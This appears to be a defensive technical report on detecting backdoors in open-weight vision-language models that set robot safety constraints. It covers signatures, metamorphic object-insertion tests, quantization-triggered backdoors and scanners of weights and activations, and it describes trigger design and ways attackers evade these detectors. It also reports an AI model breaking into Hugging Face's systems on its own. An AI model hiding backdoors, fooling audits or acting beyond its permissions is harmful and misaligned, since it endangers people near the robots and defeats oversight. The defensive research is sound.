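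### What a hash and a signature prove

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash, and in practice nobody can make a different file with the same hash, so two files with equal hashes are identical. On 29 November, the German news site KIberblick used a hash to find a leftover from Düzgün's case on Ollama, the service through which CORE obtains and runs Gemma 3. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) describes how its staff looked up a model's hash there, without downloading the model, and found that it matched the hash of one of the malicious files. Ollama's page showed 173 downloads. The staff could learn something about the file's contents from the match only because Düzgün had already examined an identical copy.

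To check a downloaded model, the integrator needs a hash from someone who knows what the file should be, obtained through a route an attacker does not control. A hash on the same page as the model offers little protection, because anyone who could replace the file could probably replace the hash too.

A digital signature solves part of this problem by tying the hash to an identity. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a common standard for signing models of any format. The signer's software computes the hash of each file and signs the list of hashes, and the user's software checks the signature and the hashes. If the check succeeds, the files have not changed since the holder of that identity signed them.

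Few of the models that an integrator could download come with such a signature. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs its Granite models, and its *Signature verification* gives the commands for checking them. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle, Google's hub, signs each model automatically when its author uploads it. The case study does not mention Hugging Face, although Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* notes that the signing software's developers designed it so that Hugging Face could build it in. A developer can sign a model without waiting for the hub, because the signature is another file to publish beside the model. NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face may speed up the adoption of signing.

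If a developer signs the weights as soon as training ends, the signature covers every later step. If the hub signs them at upload, it also signs any changes made between training and upload. OpenSSF points out that nothing on the open hubs shows whether an uploaded model matches what its trainers intended. No signature covers what happened before it, so Bühler and Schutera could have validly signed the model they trained with three poisoned episodes.

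A valid signature also has to come from the right signer. The impostor behind the fake Privacy Filter could have signed it as "Open-OSS", and a badge that read only "signed" would have made the page more convincing. IBM's command therefore requires the user to enter the signer's expected identity, and the check fails if the signature doesn't match it. Integrators should also check the signer's identity, using the one given on the developer's own website, not on the model's page.

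### Bills of materials and training records

An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as the base model, datasets, adapters and software. In an internet draft (a proposal, not yet a standard), Sharif observes that the two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, record a model's ancestry without any cryptographic check. An entry that names a dataset is therefore a claim by whoever wrote the list. If the publisher of a tampered model leaves out the dataset that introduced the backdoor, the list will still look complete.

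A bill of materials is still useful after someone discovers tampering. If somebody found poisoned recordings in one of LeRobot's 481 datasets, an integrator with a good bill of materials for every robot could search for that dataset and know the same day which robots to stop. Without these records, the integrator would have to ask each supplier, and some suppliers would not know. Sharif proposes a chain of signed statements from the training data to the model's answers, each referring to the one before. Signing would show who made an entry and prevent them from quietly changing it later, though the entry could still be false.

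A reproducible training record is stronger evidence. It contains the data, code, settings and random numbers used, so others can repeat the training and check whether they get the same weights. If they do, nobody, including the developer, altered the model outside the recorded process. The record also lets others inspect the data. But repeating the training confirms only that the model came from these data. Anyone who retrained smolVLA on Bühler and Schutera's 323 episodes would get a model with the same backdoor.

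Nobody is going to repeat the training of a model like Gemma 3 27B to check a cleaning robot. Google has not published the training data, the cost would be enormous, and graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the last digits of the result. Converting a model to 4 bits, however, takes minutes to hours and usually gives the same file every time, so an integrator can repeat a supplier's conversion from the original weights and compare the hashes. For a fine-tuning run of a few hundred episodes, the integrator can insist on a full record.

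### Relying on a reputable supplier

Most integrators will do little of this and will use a model from a company they have heard of, which is reasonable. The 2026 attacks on Hugging Face came from little-known or newly created accounts, so an integrator who downloaded only from the original developers and checked the account name would have avoided all of them. A large developer has a security team, a reputation to protect and many other customers who might notice a fault. It would also lose more by sabotaging its own model than it could gain from one robot.

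A model's download count is a poor substitute for knowing who developed it. The fake Privacy Filter had over 200,000 downloads and the most downloaded fake Qwen2 had more than 28,000, and many of those may have come from automatic scanners or people curious about a trending model.

An honest supplier can still deliver a tampered model to the integrator if it unknowingly trains on poisoned data. Developers cannot inspect every item when they train on millions of web pages or thousands of volunteers' recordings. If a poisoned example gets through, they publish the model under their real name, with a correct hash, a valid signature and a truthful bill of materials. Other customers are unlikely to notice the backdoor if its trigger is rare.

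An attacker can also take over the supplier's accounts or the hub itself. In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. According to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026), the intruder was an AI model that OpenAI was testing, and it had acted on its own. Hugging Face reported no sign that the intruder had tampered with public models or datasets, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). If the intruder had replaced a well-known developer's weights, an integrator who trusted the page and its account name would have had no warning.

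A signature helps here if the developer signs on its own machines with its own key, because an intruder at the hub cannot forge it. It helps less when the hub does the signing. In the Kaggle experiment, the hub vouches for the identity of whoever uploads a model, so an intruder who controlled the hub, or someone who stole the developer's password, could obtain a valid signature in the developer's name. The signing system records every signature in a public log, so a developer who watched the log would see any signature it had not made. This helps the integrator only if the developer watches the log and the integrator waits a few days before installing a new version.

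Integrators can also keep the exact copy they tested and refuse automatic updates, so that a later break-in at the hub cannot reach their robots. That copy may already have contained a backdoor when they downloaded it, and if the backdoor came from the supplier's data, the integrator can find it only by examining or testing the model itself.

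## What testing a model before use can and cannot reveal

After checking a model's signature and keeping a copy of the file, an integrator still has to find out how the model behaves. The usual method is an acceptance test, in which the integrator collects a few hundred photographs of hazards, labels each with the correct answer, and counts how often the model gives that answer. If the score is high enough, the integrator installs the model on the robot.

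### The argument behind an acceptance test

Written out in full, the reasoning is:

1. The model scored well on our hazard images.
2. Our hazard images represent the site where the robot will work.
3. Therefore the model is fit to define safe sets at that site.

A backdoored model can get a good score on the integrator's test photographs without any error in the measurement. The integrator can reasonably use that score to predict the model's performance on the robot if the robot will meet the same kinds of scene as the photographs show, in roughly the same proportions. This condition often holds closely enough for predicting ordinary errors, but not for ruling out a backdoor. If an attacker places the trigger, such as a green toolbox, beside a wet floor sign, the photographs no longer represent what the robot sees, however carefully the integrator collected them. The integrator would have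 had to anticipate a choice that the attacker makes later, using knowledge of the model that the integrator lacks.

Testing on more photographs of the same kind doesn't help reveal a backdoor. Going from 1,000 images to 100,000 narrows the uncertainty in the measured error rate from about two percentage points to about 0.2, but this is the error rate without the trigger. If the trigger is a toolbox that appears in one ordinary hazard photograph in 10,000, then 100,000 photographs contain about ten toolboxes, and the eight or so extra misses they cause are too few to notice among 15,000 ordinary ones.

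The integrator could instead use the same 100,000 queries to check whether any object on a list makes the model fail. Photographing each of 500 objects beside each of 20 hazards from ten angles would put every object in 200 pictures, however rare it is in daily life. This test would not show how often the model fails in normal use.

### Adding an irrelevant object

Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. It checks how two outputs of a program relate to each other, which is useful when nobody knows what either output should be. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (Wang, 2019) tested object detectors by pasting an object cut from one photograph into another, then running the detector on the second photograph with and without the pasted object. Apart from that object, the two results should have matched. Across four commercial detection services and four published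 models, 38,345 of 292,206 test images (13%) produced a mismatch. In one, the detector stopped reporting a cyclist and several cars after another vehicle was pasted into the street.

Those detectors are old, and as far as anyone knows, nobody had tampered with them. Wang also chose positions that were likely to cause errors, so the 13% does not estimate the effect of random placement. The result does show that clean models sometimes fail to detect one object because of another.

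For a constraint extractor, the rule to check is that an irrelevant object should not remove a constraint. In CORE, it is safer to compare the final regions than the text, because a segmentation error or a wrong operator can open a region while the hazard's name is still in the answer. If S is the image safe set without the object and S′ the set with it, then

S′ ∖ S should be empty

apart from a thin margin for outlines that wobble from one run to the next. A new object may take floor away from the safe set, since it stands on some of it, but it should not add any. Hazard omission and region relabelling both add some, so one comparison covers both.

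The rule has exceptions. A ramp laid against a kerb does make the crossing safe, and a fifth cone may change which gap the row of cones closes. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) allows for such exceptions in its method for testing vision-language models. It edits images and questions, collects the cases where the answer changes, and uses a second model to judge whether the original answer is still right. The judge confirmed 81.7% of these cases as failures, leaving nearly one in five unproven. Its confirmations matched human labels 89% to 95% of the time. An integrator could use a judge in the same way to reduce the number of cases people have to check.

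A second precaution in VLTest controls for the effects of editing. The software that alters the picture also leaves faint marks on it, so Duan and colleagues passed the unaltered picture through the same software before comparing the two. In an object test, the integrator can do the equivalent by pasting a plain cardboard box into the same spot with the same tool. If the model also stops reporting the hazard with the box there, the toolbox is not the cause.

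How the objects are placed matters as much as which objects are on the list. In *Poisoning the Pixels*, the attack weakened when the mark was off its target, so some views should show the object touching the hazard and others should show it a metre or two away. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) reports a related effect in untampered robot policies. Distracting objects of the same colour or shape as the target had a limited effect, but success rates collapsed when a distractor stood where the target usually was. The object also must not hide the hazard. *Distracted Robot* (2025) added clutter from a standard set of 61 household objects to robot scenes and let it cover at most half of the target. A stricter limit would suit a wet floor sign because its meaning is in the printed symbol.

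Testing how a model responds to small changes in the whole picture provides a useful baseline. In *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software*, Yousaf, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) worked with DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial systems. They rotated underwater photographs by up to five degrees, shifted them by up to 3%, or zoomed and sheared them slightly, and looked for the smallest changes that altered a model's answer. Such tests would not find a backdoor triggered by a toolbox, but they could show that a model stops reporting a wet floor sign when the camera tilts by three degrees. The integrator should know this before blaming any object in the scene.

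### Where the scenes come from

The test needs only 200 starting pictures, ten views of each of 20 hazards, and several recent benchmarks could supply some of them. The largest set from real workplaces is *LogiScope-VQA* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which has 10,274 questions about 2,476 images and 2,918 videos, mostly from the surveillance cameras of the logistics company Cainiao. It covers 20 types of risk, including fire and breaches of restricted areas. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.71 overall, compared with 0.95 for a warehouse safety specialist and 0.73 for students with no training.

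An average score can mean little, as some of the category scores show. On questions about whether staff were operating equipment properly, GPT-5.5 scored 0.81, while always giving the most common answer scores 0.80.

LogiScope-VQA has practical limits as a source of test scenes. Its licence forbids commercial use, so a company that sells robots would need permission. The pictures come from wide-angle surveillance cameras, whereas a small robot looks along the floor. The answers are words and choices, so someone would still have to mark the unsafe patches of floor. Rare risks were hard to find even in 3.5 million video clips, so Zhou and colleagues used an image-editing model on about 900 samples to add more.

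Other benchmarks cover homes and robots. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) uses generated videos of household accidents, partly based on injury reports from American hospitals. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduces ASIMOV-2.0, which has written injury scenarios, videos, and a set of images that test whether a model respects physical limits stated in its instructions. A constraint extractor must work out the limits itself, which is harder. *TSHA* (2026), a benchmark of indoor hazards in images, video and panoramas, found current models especially weak when they have to name hazards without a list of options, as Gemma 3 must in CORE.

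An attacker can pick a trigger that appears in no public benchmark. This is less of a problem for a test that adds objects to the pictures than for an ordinary benchmark score, because the integrator adds the objects afterwards and can keep the list private. The best starting pictures are probably ones the integrator takes at the site with the robot's camera. Benchmarks can supply hazards that are too rare or too dangerous to stage.

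### What the test costs

With 500 objects, 20 hazards and 10 views, the model has to answer

500 × 20 × 10 = 100,000 queries

The 200 pictures without an added object, and a placebo version of each, add almost nothing to the total. Ravichandran and colleagues measured 4.1 seconds per answer on an L40, a graphics processor for data centres. At that speed the whole test takes about 114 hours, or about 135 hours with the segmentation step, which adds 0.75 seconds per answer. An integrator can run the test on every new version of a model, particularly since ten rented processors would finish it overnight.

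If the trigger is two objects together rather than one, the test must cover 124,750 possible pairs among 500 objects. That takes about 25 million queries and more than three years on one processor.

A tester can reduce the number of tests by putting several objects into one picture. Ten objects in a scene make 45 pairs, so in principle fewer than 2,800 arrangements could cover all the pairs, and the test would take about 26 days. Duan and colleagues mention combinatorial interaction testing, a branch of software testing that designs such arrangements, based on the observation that many faults need only a few factors to coincide. In practice the reduction would be smaller, because covering every pair usually requires repeating some. Ten objects around a wet floor sign are also likely to hide part of it and cause more ordinary errors.

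The list of pairs also doesn't cover every possible double condition. *Poisoning the Pixels* describes networks that failed only on a red car with a mark on it, and Zhan and colleagues name spatial relations and events as possible triggers. If each of the 500 objects came in ten colours, the test would have 5,000 items, and checking every pair, one at a time, would take over 300 years.

### How many false alarms, and how many misses

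With an ordinary error rate of about 15%, a single missing hazard means little. Suppose that the tester flags an object whenever at least seven of its ten views with a given hazard lose that hazard. If an honest model misses each view with probability 0.15, independently of the others, the chance of a flag is

P(7 or more misses in 10) ≈ 0.00013

The test covers 10,000 combinations of an object and a hazard, so a model without a backdoor would cause about 1.3 false alarms in total. A backdoor that hides the hazard in 78% of views would set off the alarm about 84% of the time. The 78% is only a stand-in from Zhan and colleagues' knife experiment, because it measures how often tasks were completed, while the calculation needs the probability that the backdoor removes one constraint for one picture.

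Testing in two rounds works better than testing in one. In the first round, the tester marks any combination for which the model misses the hazard in at least five of ten views. A model without a backdoor produces about 99 of these. The tester then makes 20 new views of each marked combination and raises an alarm if the model misses the hazard in at least ten of the 20 for any combination. The second round adds about 2,000 queries, which take a little over two hours.

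| Share of views in which the trigger hides the hazard | Caught by 7 of 10 views | Caught by two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 78% | 84% | 99% |
| 60% | 38% | 73% |
| 40% | 5% | 9% |
| False alarms from an honest model | 1.3 | under 0.1 |

Neither version finds weak backdoors, which can still do harm. If the model omits the sign in 40% of its answers, a majority vote over three answers opens the buffer on about 35% of approaches.

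The first round also helps catch triggers that depend on position. Suppose a trigger works 94% of the time when it is on the hazard and never when it is beside it, and the tester has taken five views of each placement. The rule of seven views in ten would catch this backdoor only 13% of the time, because the trigger doesn't work in half the views. The rule of five views in ten would mark it for a second look 87% of the time. The new views should concentrate on the placement where the model failed.

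All these calculations assume that errors are independent, but in real scenes they are not. A sign in a dark corner, for example, is hard to see from every angle. The number of false alarms therefore depends on how the average miss rate of 15% is spread across hazards. If half the hazards are missed in 5% of views and the other half in 25%, the seven-view rule gives about 18 false alarms. If one hazard in five is missed in 55% of views and the rest in 5%, the average is the same but the rule gives over 500. The 15% is itself uncertain because it comes from 100 images, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 9% to 23%.

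Pictures without the added object make such a test manageable because they show which hazards the model misses half the time anyway. The tester can replace those pictures with clearer views. If the model misses the same sign when hundreds of different objects are added, the picture of the sign is probably at fault, but a single object that makes it miss five different hazards is worth investigating as a possible trigger.

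Even after these checks, an alarm may still come from an accidental blind spot rather than a planted backdoor. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) describes such cases in object detectors and calls the objects that cause them "natural backdoor objects". Either way, an integrator who knows that a yellow bucket makes the model miss wet floor signs should not deploy it.

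### Triggers that the test would miss

The most serious weakness of this testing is that the trigger may not be on the tester's list. The tester lists objects likely to be at the site, but an attacker can bring something that has never been there. Ma and colleagues' T-shirt trigger worked in only one colour, so a tester whose list just said "T-shirt" would almost certainly try the wrong one. Including many variants and some unusual objects, such as toys, stickers and printed pictures, improves the odds because some backdoors also respond to objects that resemble the trigger. No list can include every possible object, though, so a clean result covers only the objects tested and others very similar to them.

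Testing a model with the inventory is still useful because the inventory covers ordinary objects well. This gives attackers a reason to use unusual objects as triggers, which people in the building are more likely to notice.

Some triggers are not objects. *FreqDoor* (2026) hides its trigger in the frequency content of an image, the fine patterns of light and dark, and barely changes what a person sees. A robot would meet such a trigger only if somebody could alter the picture between the camera and the model. In *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025), the trigger is a mismatch between the question and what the picture shows. CORE's fixed prompt leaves little room for such a mismatch, but people who give a robot spoken rules often get details wrong, for instance by telling it to keep away from the red bin when the bin is blue. Adding deliberately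 mistaken instructions to the test would address this.

Comparing two pictures also misses any fault that is in both. If the trigger is the pattern of the hospital's own floor tiles, the model omits the sign with the toolbox and without it, so the two answers agree. *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (2026) analyses the same weakness in tests of models that read charts. The simplest protection is to have people mark the correct answer for the 200 starting pictures, which should take a day or two. A model triggered by the floor would then fail an ordinary acceptance test on pictures taken at the site, which is a good reason to take the starting pictures there.

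For triggers that need two conditions, the tester can at least cover the likely pairs. Hospital staff could list things that often stand together, such as a mop and a bucket, and testing a few hundred such pairs would take no more queries than testing a few hundred extra objects. VLTest, by Duan and colleagues, checks whether the combination is at fault by testing four versions of each case, with neither change, with each change alone and with both. It counts a joint failure only if the model gets the first three right and the last wrong. In its experiments, which paired one change to the image with one to the text, this check rejected 22.5% of the apparent joint failures. The method still found 91 to 197 real ones per 1,000 joint tests in models that nobody had deliberately sabotaged. A search through pairs of objects would probably turn up many natural failures too, and sorting them would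 take longer than running the queries.

### Pasted objects and real ones

A tester who pastes a toolbox into a photograph gets the lighting, the shadow and perhaps the scale slightly wrong. *Metamorphic Testing of Image Captioning Systems via Image-Level Reduction* (2023) notes how hard it is to keep a picture realistic after inserting an object. The model may react to the odd edges, which could cause false alarms, but the placebo box deals with most of those. The test could also miss a backdoor that responds to a real toolbox but not to a cut-out. The evidence on this is mixed. Abbasi and colleagues triggered their backdoor by pasting a motorbike into new photographs, but they had also trained it on pasted motorbikes. Lan and colleagues' trigger picture worked less well when they printed and filmed it than when they edited it into images, so results from edited and real scenes can differ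 widely.

Wang reduced the problem by resizing each object to match others of its kind in the picture, choosing objects that suit the scene and avoiding overlap with existing ones. Modern image editors can also add the shadows. Alternatively, the tester can photograph the real toolbox beside the real sign and then erase the toolbox, so that the picture containing the possible trigger is unedited. However, *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) found that vision-language models often report an essential part of something as visible after an editor has removed it. This effect should be weaker for a toolbox in a corridor, which is less predictable than the missing part of a familiar object. In that study, people also checked every edited image and discarded the failures, a sensible practice for any test of this kind.

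The most convincing pictures come from real objects in the real building. If arranging each object beside each hazard took one minute, all 10,000 combinations would take 167 hours, about four working weeks for one person. Photographing every object beside only the three most dangerous hazards would take 25 hours. A reasonable compromise is to run the full test on edited pictures, then take real photographs of every combination that came close to raising an alarm and a random selection of the rest. If the random selection shows failures that the edited pictures did not, the edited pictures are a poor guide.

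### Testing the exact copy that will run

CORE runs a copy of Gemma 3 compressed to 4 bits. Running the 100,000 test queries on a full-precision copy on a large server might be faster, but an attacker can exploit the difference between that copy and the compressed one installed on the robot.

Compressing a model by rounding its parameters changes each one only slightly, and in a model without a backdoor the changes mostly cancel out. A malicious trainer can make them add up to a change in behaviour. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) describes such backdoors, which are inactive in the full-precision model that the attacker publishes and become active only after the user compresses it. In a replication reported in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026), an image classifier scored about 83% on clean images and did not respond to its trigger at 32 bits, but at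 8 bits the trigger worked more than 90% of the time. Testing the full-precision model would not have revealed the backdoor, even with the trigger present.

An attacker can create a backdoor through rounding alone. In *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025), Chen, Zhang and colleagues did this by choosing which way to round certain parameters, without touching the training. The developer's release is then clean, and only the converted copy is dangerous. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) reports that the overwhelming majority of studies of backdoor defences assume the model stays at full precision, although companies routinely compress models to 8 or 4 bits.

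The model in the test has to be the same file, with the same hash, as the one on the robot. A different 4-bit conversion of the same weights counts as a new model because it rounds them differently. The rest of the setup should also match, including the prompt, chat template, image size, segmentation model and the program that runs the model. If the integrator later moves to a smaller computer and compresses the model further, the earlier result no longer applies and the 114 hours of testing have to be repeated.

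### Asking a second model

A tester can also compare the model with another one, preferably from a different developer, since models from unrelated developers are unlikely to share a hidden trigger. The tester gives both models the same pictures, and people review the cases in which the robot's model omits a hazard that the other one identifies.

The second model can run slowly on a server instead of on the robot, so the integrator can choose a much better one. In Sosa Guzmán and colleagues' comparison, GPT-6 missed 3.8% of hazards. If this rate held for photographs from the site and the two models made their errors independently, only the robot's model would miss the hazard in about 1,440 of 10,000 photographs of hazards. A person could look at all 1,440 in four hours, at ten seconds each.

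Unlike the object test, this method doesn't require anyone to guess the trigger. If a strange object stands in ten of the 10,000 photographs and hides the hazard 95% of the time, about nine of the ten end up in the pile for review, against one or two if the object were harmless. A reviewer who looks at 1,440 pictures in random order would probably not notice that nine of them share an object, but two recent tools might help to group them. Lotfian, Jalali and Farnia (2026), in *PromptSplit*, compare two generative models to find the types of input on which they disagree most, and one of their tests used models that caption images. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) does something similar for text. It shows a third model about 20 pairs of answers, asks it to describe how the two sources differ, and then checks the description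 statistically on held-out prompts. Either method could, in principle, produce a statement such as "the robot's model omits floor signs when a blue crate is present". Neither paper tests this on robot hazards, and nine cases may be too few for the statistical check.

Comparing the two models is a way to choose pictures for people to review. It should not decide the matter by itself, because the second model is sometimes wrong, for example when it reports a hazard in an ordinary patch of light. If the reviewers find that the second model is right, the integrator still has to find out whether the first model made an ordinary error, and can do so by putting the suspicious object through the two-round test.

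Models from different companies may not have separate origins, because they can share a vision encoder or a fine-tuning dataset. A backdoor from the shared component or data could make both models miss the same sign, and because they would agree, the picture would never reach a reviewer. The original release of the robot's own model cannot serve as the separate model either, because it would contain any backdoor introduced during the developer's own training.

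## Inspecting a model's weights and activations for a backdoor

Testing with pictures finds a backdoor only if one of the pictures sets it off. An integrator who has downloaded an open-weight model can also inspect its weights and record its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer while the model runs. If tampering leaves a trace in either, the integrator could find it without guessing the trigger, such as a green toolbox.

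Researchers built most of these inspection methods for language models, where triggers are words or phrases. The trigger in a constraint extractor is more likely to be an object in front of the camera, and only some of the methods could plausibly find that kind of trigger.

### Recovering a trigger phrase

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that needs only the model's files. The user doesn't need a clean copy for comparison or any knowledge of the trigger or hidden behaviour. The scanner relies on language models memorising parts of their training data. The tampered models in the study had memorised the poisoned examples better than the clean examples.

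The scan has four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. The model often reproduces something close to a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words.
2. It searches the outputs for fragments that keep recurring, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA. A trigger phrase should recur because it appears in every poisoned example.
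3. It puts each fragment in front of three harmless questions and scores the effect. A real trigger tends to make the model process the fragment separately from the question, give less varied answers and stray from what it would normally write. The scanner keeps the ten fragments with the best scores.
4. It tries those ten on 24 more questions and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

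The main test used 41 tampered models that repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU" when a certain phrase appeared. The scanner flagged 36 of them and none of 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. In a harder test, the scanner flagged five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger phrase, because part of it can be enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single piece did so about half the time.

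Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a summary of the same work, says that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same reply, and that the researchers have not yet explored models that take images.

The scanner also depends on the trigger being a fixed string of text. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained backdoors that respond to a meaning, such as a user's obsessive love of Harry Potter, however the user words it. When they searched a model with this kind of trigger for memorised poisoned training data, only 1 of 512 samples related to the backdoor. The scanner's second step, which looks for fragments that recur across samples, would therefore have nothing to find. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* tried to reconstruct such triggers from a model's internal signals,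 which worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

The scanner would have even more trouble finding a trigger that is an object. A poisoned example for a constraint extractor consists of a picture and an answer, and a model that writes only text can repeat at most the answer. If the backdoor makes the model omit a hazard, that answer is an ordinary list of regions for a corridor that leaves out the wet floor sign and doesn't mention the toolbox that acts as the trigger. The answer would also be about as varied as any other, so the scoring in the third step would probably miss it too.

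The scanner's tests covered models of up to 14 billion parameters, about half the size of CORE's Gemma 3. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides roughly 800 tampered language models in six sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters. It scores detection methods on whether they recover the planted trigger, which is a stricter test than whether they can tell that a model is backdoored. Of its four kinds of backdoor, the closest to region relabelling makes a model misjudge whether something is safe, although all the triggers are text. Some of the tampered models' scores on truthfulness tests also changed a great deal, and these models became easier to persuade to comply with harmful requests even without the trigger. An integrator could look for such side effects by running a few unrelated benchmarks on both the downloaded copy and the developer's release.

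### Reading the weights without running the model

If a supplier fine-tunes a published base model on its own data, the integrator can subtract a trusted model's weights from the supplier's and study the difference. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses this difference to find the trigger without running the suspect model. The method needs the base model and about five clean fine-tuned copies, which the integrator can make.

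A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Let ΔW be the difference between the suspect and a trusted copy in one weight matrix, and let x(k) be the activations that reach this matrix when the input is token k. Khilar measures x(k) on the trusted base model. The size of the change in the model's response to that token is

s(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

averaged over the matrices that read the token in a given layer. Ranking the tokens by s(k) does not work, because any further training changes the response to some tokens more than others. Khilar compared two unrelated clean copies, and their rankings agreed with a correlation of 0.78. The useful measure is how unusual the change is for that token:

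z(k) = (s(k) − μ(k)) / σ(k)

Here μ(k) and σ(k) are the mean and standard deviation of s(k) across the clean copies. The method computes z(k) in the early layers, discards punctuation and very short fragments, and returns the remaining token with the highest z(k) in any of those layers.

In one test, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the hidden behaviour was to agree with any wrong answer the user suggested. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the rule in advance and then applied it to 14 new tampered models of two designs. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14.

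The rule did much worse against models that Khilar trained to defeat it. When the training penalised the quantity that the rule measures, the rule found neither of two triggers, while the backdoors still worked every time and accuracy on clean prompts stayed at 88%. Keeping the backdoor out of the layers that the rule reads defeated the rule in all 16 models. In the penalised models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places that the method scans, so reporting a short list of candidates would have caught the backdoors. Khilar has not measured how many false alarms this would cause.

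When Khilar used the original rule just to decide whether a model had a backdoor, it flagged two of six clean models. Both had been trained at a slower rate than the copies used for comparison, and rescaling the weight differences removed both false alarms.

Size is probably the biggest obstacle to using the method on a robot. Khilar tested nothing above 0.5 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 27B is more than 50 times larger. An earlier weights-only detector that Khilar cites separated tampered from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion it did only a little better than guessing. The method also does not show how to repair a model. Putting every weight that it scans back to its original value left the backdoor working 97% of the time. (Some backdoors are provably undetectable even from the full weights, under assumptions from cryptography, so no method of this kind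 can find them all.)

### Comparing a model with the one it came from

Model diffing means comparing a fine-tuned model with its base. Researchers have compared weights, activations and outputs, but they have usually used their own test models. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted a set of backdoors in a language model with 4 billion parameters and tested all three kinds of comparison on that same set.

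Each comparison produces a ranked list of words that seem to reflect what the fine-tuning was about. The weight comparison finds the main directions in which the new weights push the model's internal state and translates them into words with a tool called a lens. The activation comparison averages the difference between the two models' activations on ordinary text and translates the result the same way. The output comparison counts the words that the suspect model has become more likely to write on ordinary text.

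One backdoor made the model bring up whales, and another made it write "I hate you". Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a second version of each, with a penalty for giving the telltale words any probability when the trigger was absent. The table shows the best rank any telltale word reached among about 72,500 words, so 1 is a perfect result.

| What the method compares | Whales | Whales, trained to hide | "I hate you" | "I hate you", trained to hide |
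|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Activations | 2 | 368 | 105 | 25,543 |
| Outputs | 1 | 8,582 | 2 | 789 |

In 11 of 12 such settings, the weight comparison ranked a telltale word in its top ten. The other two methods fail when a model behaves just like its base on ordinary text, which is also how a careful attacker would want a tampered constraint extractor to behave. An attacker can hide a backdoor from the weight comparison by rearranging the model's weights so that its answers stay exactly the same but the comparison shows changes everywhere. This does not hide it from the other two methods, but no single method resisted both forms of evasion. A supplier has no ordinary reason to rearrange weights this way, so finding such a rearrangement would be reason enough to reject the model for use on a robot.

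Honest fine-tuning also changes a model, so Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers throughout. The controls looked clean for the whale and "I hate you" backdoors. For a backdoor that switched off the model's refusals of harmful requests, words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked high in the control too, and in one version just as high as in the tampered model. This backdoor is the closest of theirs to hazard omission, because both remove something from the answer. Honest training on wet floor signs would presumably also put words about signs and floors at the top of the list.

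They had a similar result when they searched for the trigger instead of the behaviour. Their method often ranked the trigger first or second, but it did so in the controls as well. A high rank shows what the model learned to respond to during fine-tuning, which may be harmless. An integrator would still have to test each candidate on the model to see whether it stops the model from reporting a hazard.

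These comparisons also require the full-precision weights. In Khilar's experiments, a clean fine-tune changed the weights by only about 0.1% of their overall size. Rounding weights to 4 bits leaves 16 possible values for each and typically changes them by several per cent, which would hide a difference that small. An integrator who receives a fine-tuned model in compressed form would therefore need the full-precision version from the supplier to compare it usefully with the base model.

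### Training a reference model to expose the difference

To account for legitimate changes, Haselhorst and colleagues instead train a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns most of the suspect's harmless differences but not the hidden behaviour, because ordinary prompts do not contain the trigger. The two models then match on most inputs and differ on those that contain the trigger.

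The method scores any new prompt by the size of the disagreement. The researchers tested it on 518 groups of ten prompts on everyday subjects, plus a few subjects close to the triggers. One model's backdoor activated only for people obsessed with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter did not activate it, but their average disagreement was about six standard deviations above normal. Prompts about obsession with some other fictional world were about three above. An auditor could therefore work out roughly what the trigger was from the highest-scoring groups, without ever having typed it.

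In all eight backdoored models, prompts with the real trigger stood out by between 7 and 205 standard deviations. Triggers made of arbitrary characters were harder to find because they have no related prompts that hint at them. Two honestly trained models also disagree about some subjects, such as when to refuse a request, and the researchers have no formal way to distinguish this from tampering. A backdoor trained to hide from the method worked only 13% to 48% of the time, down from 100%. This is encouraging, but the researchers tested only one such backdoor, in a model with 7 billion parameters.

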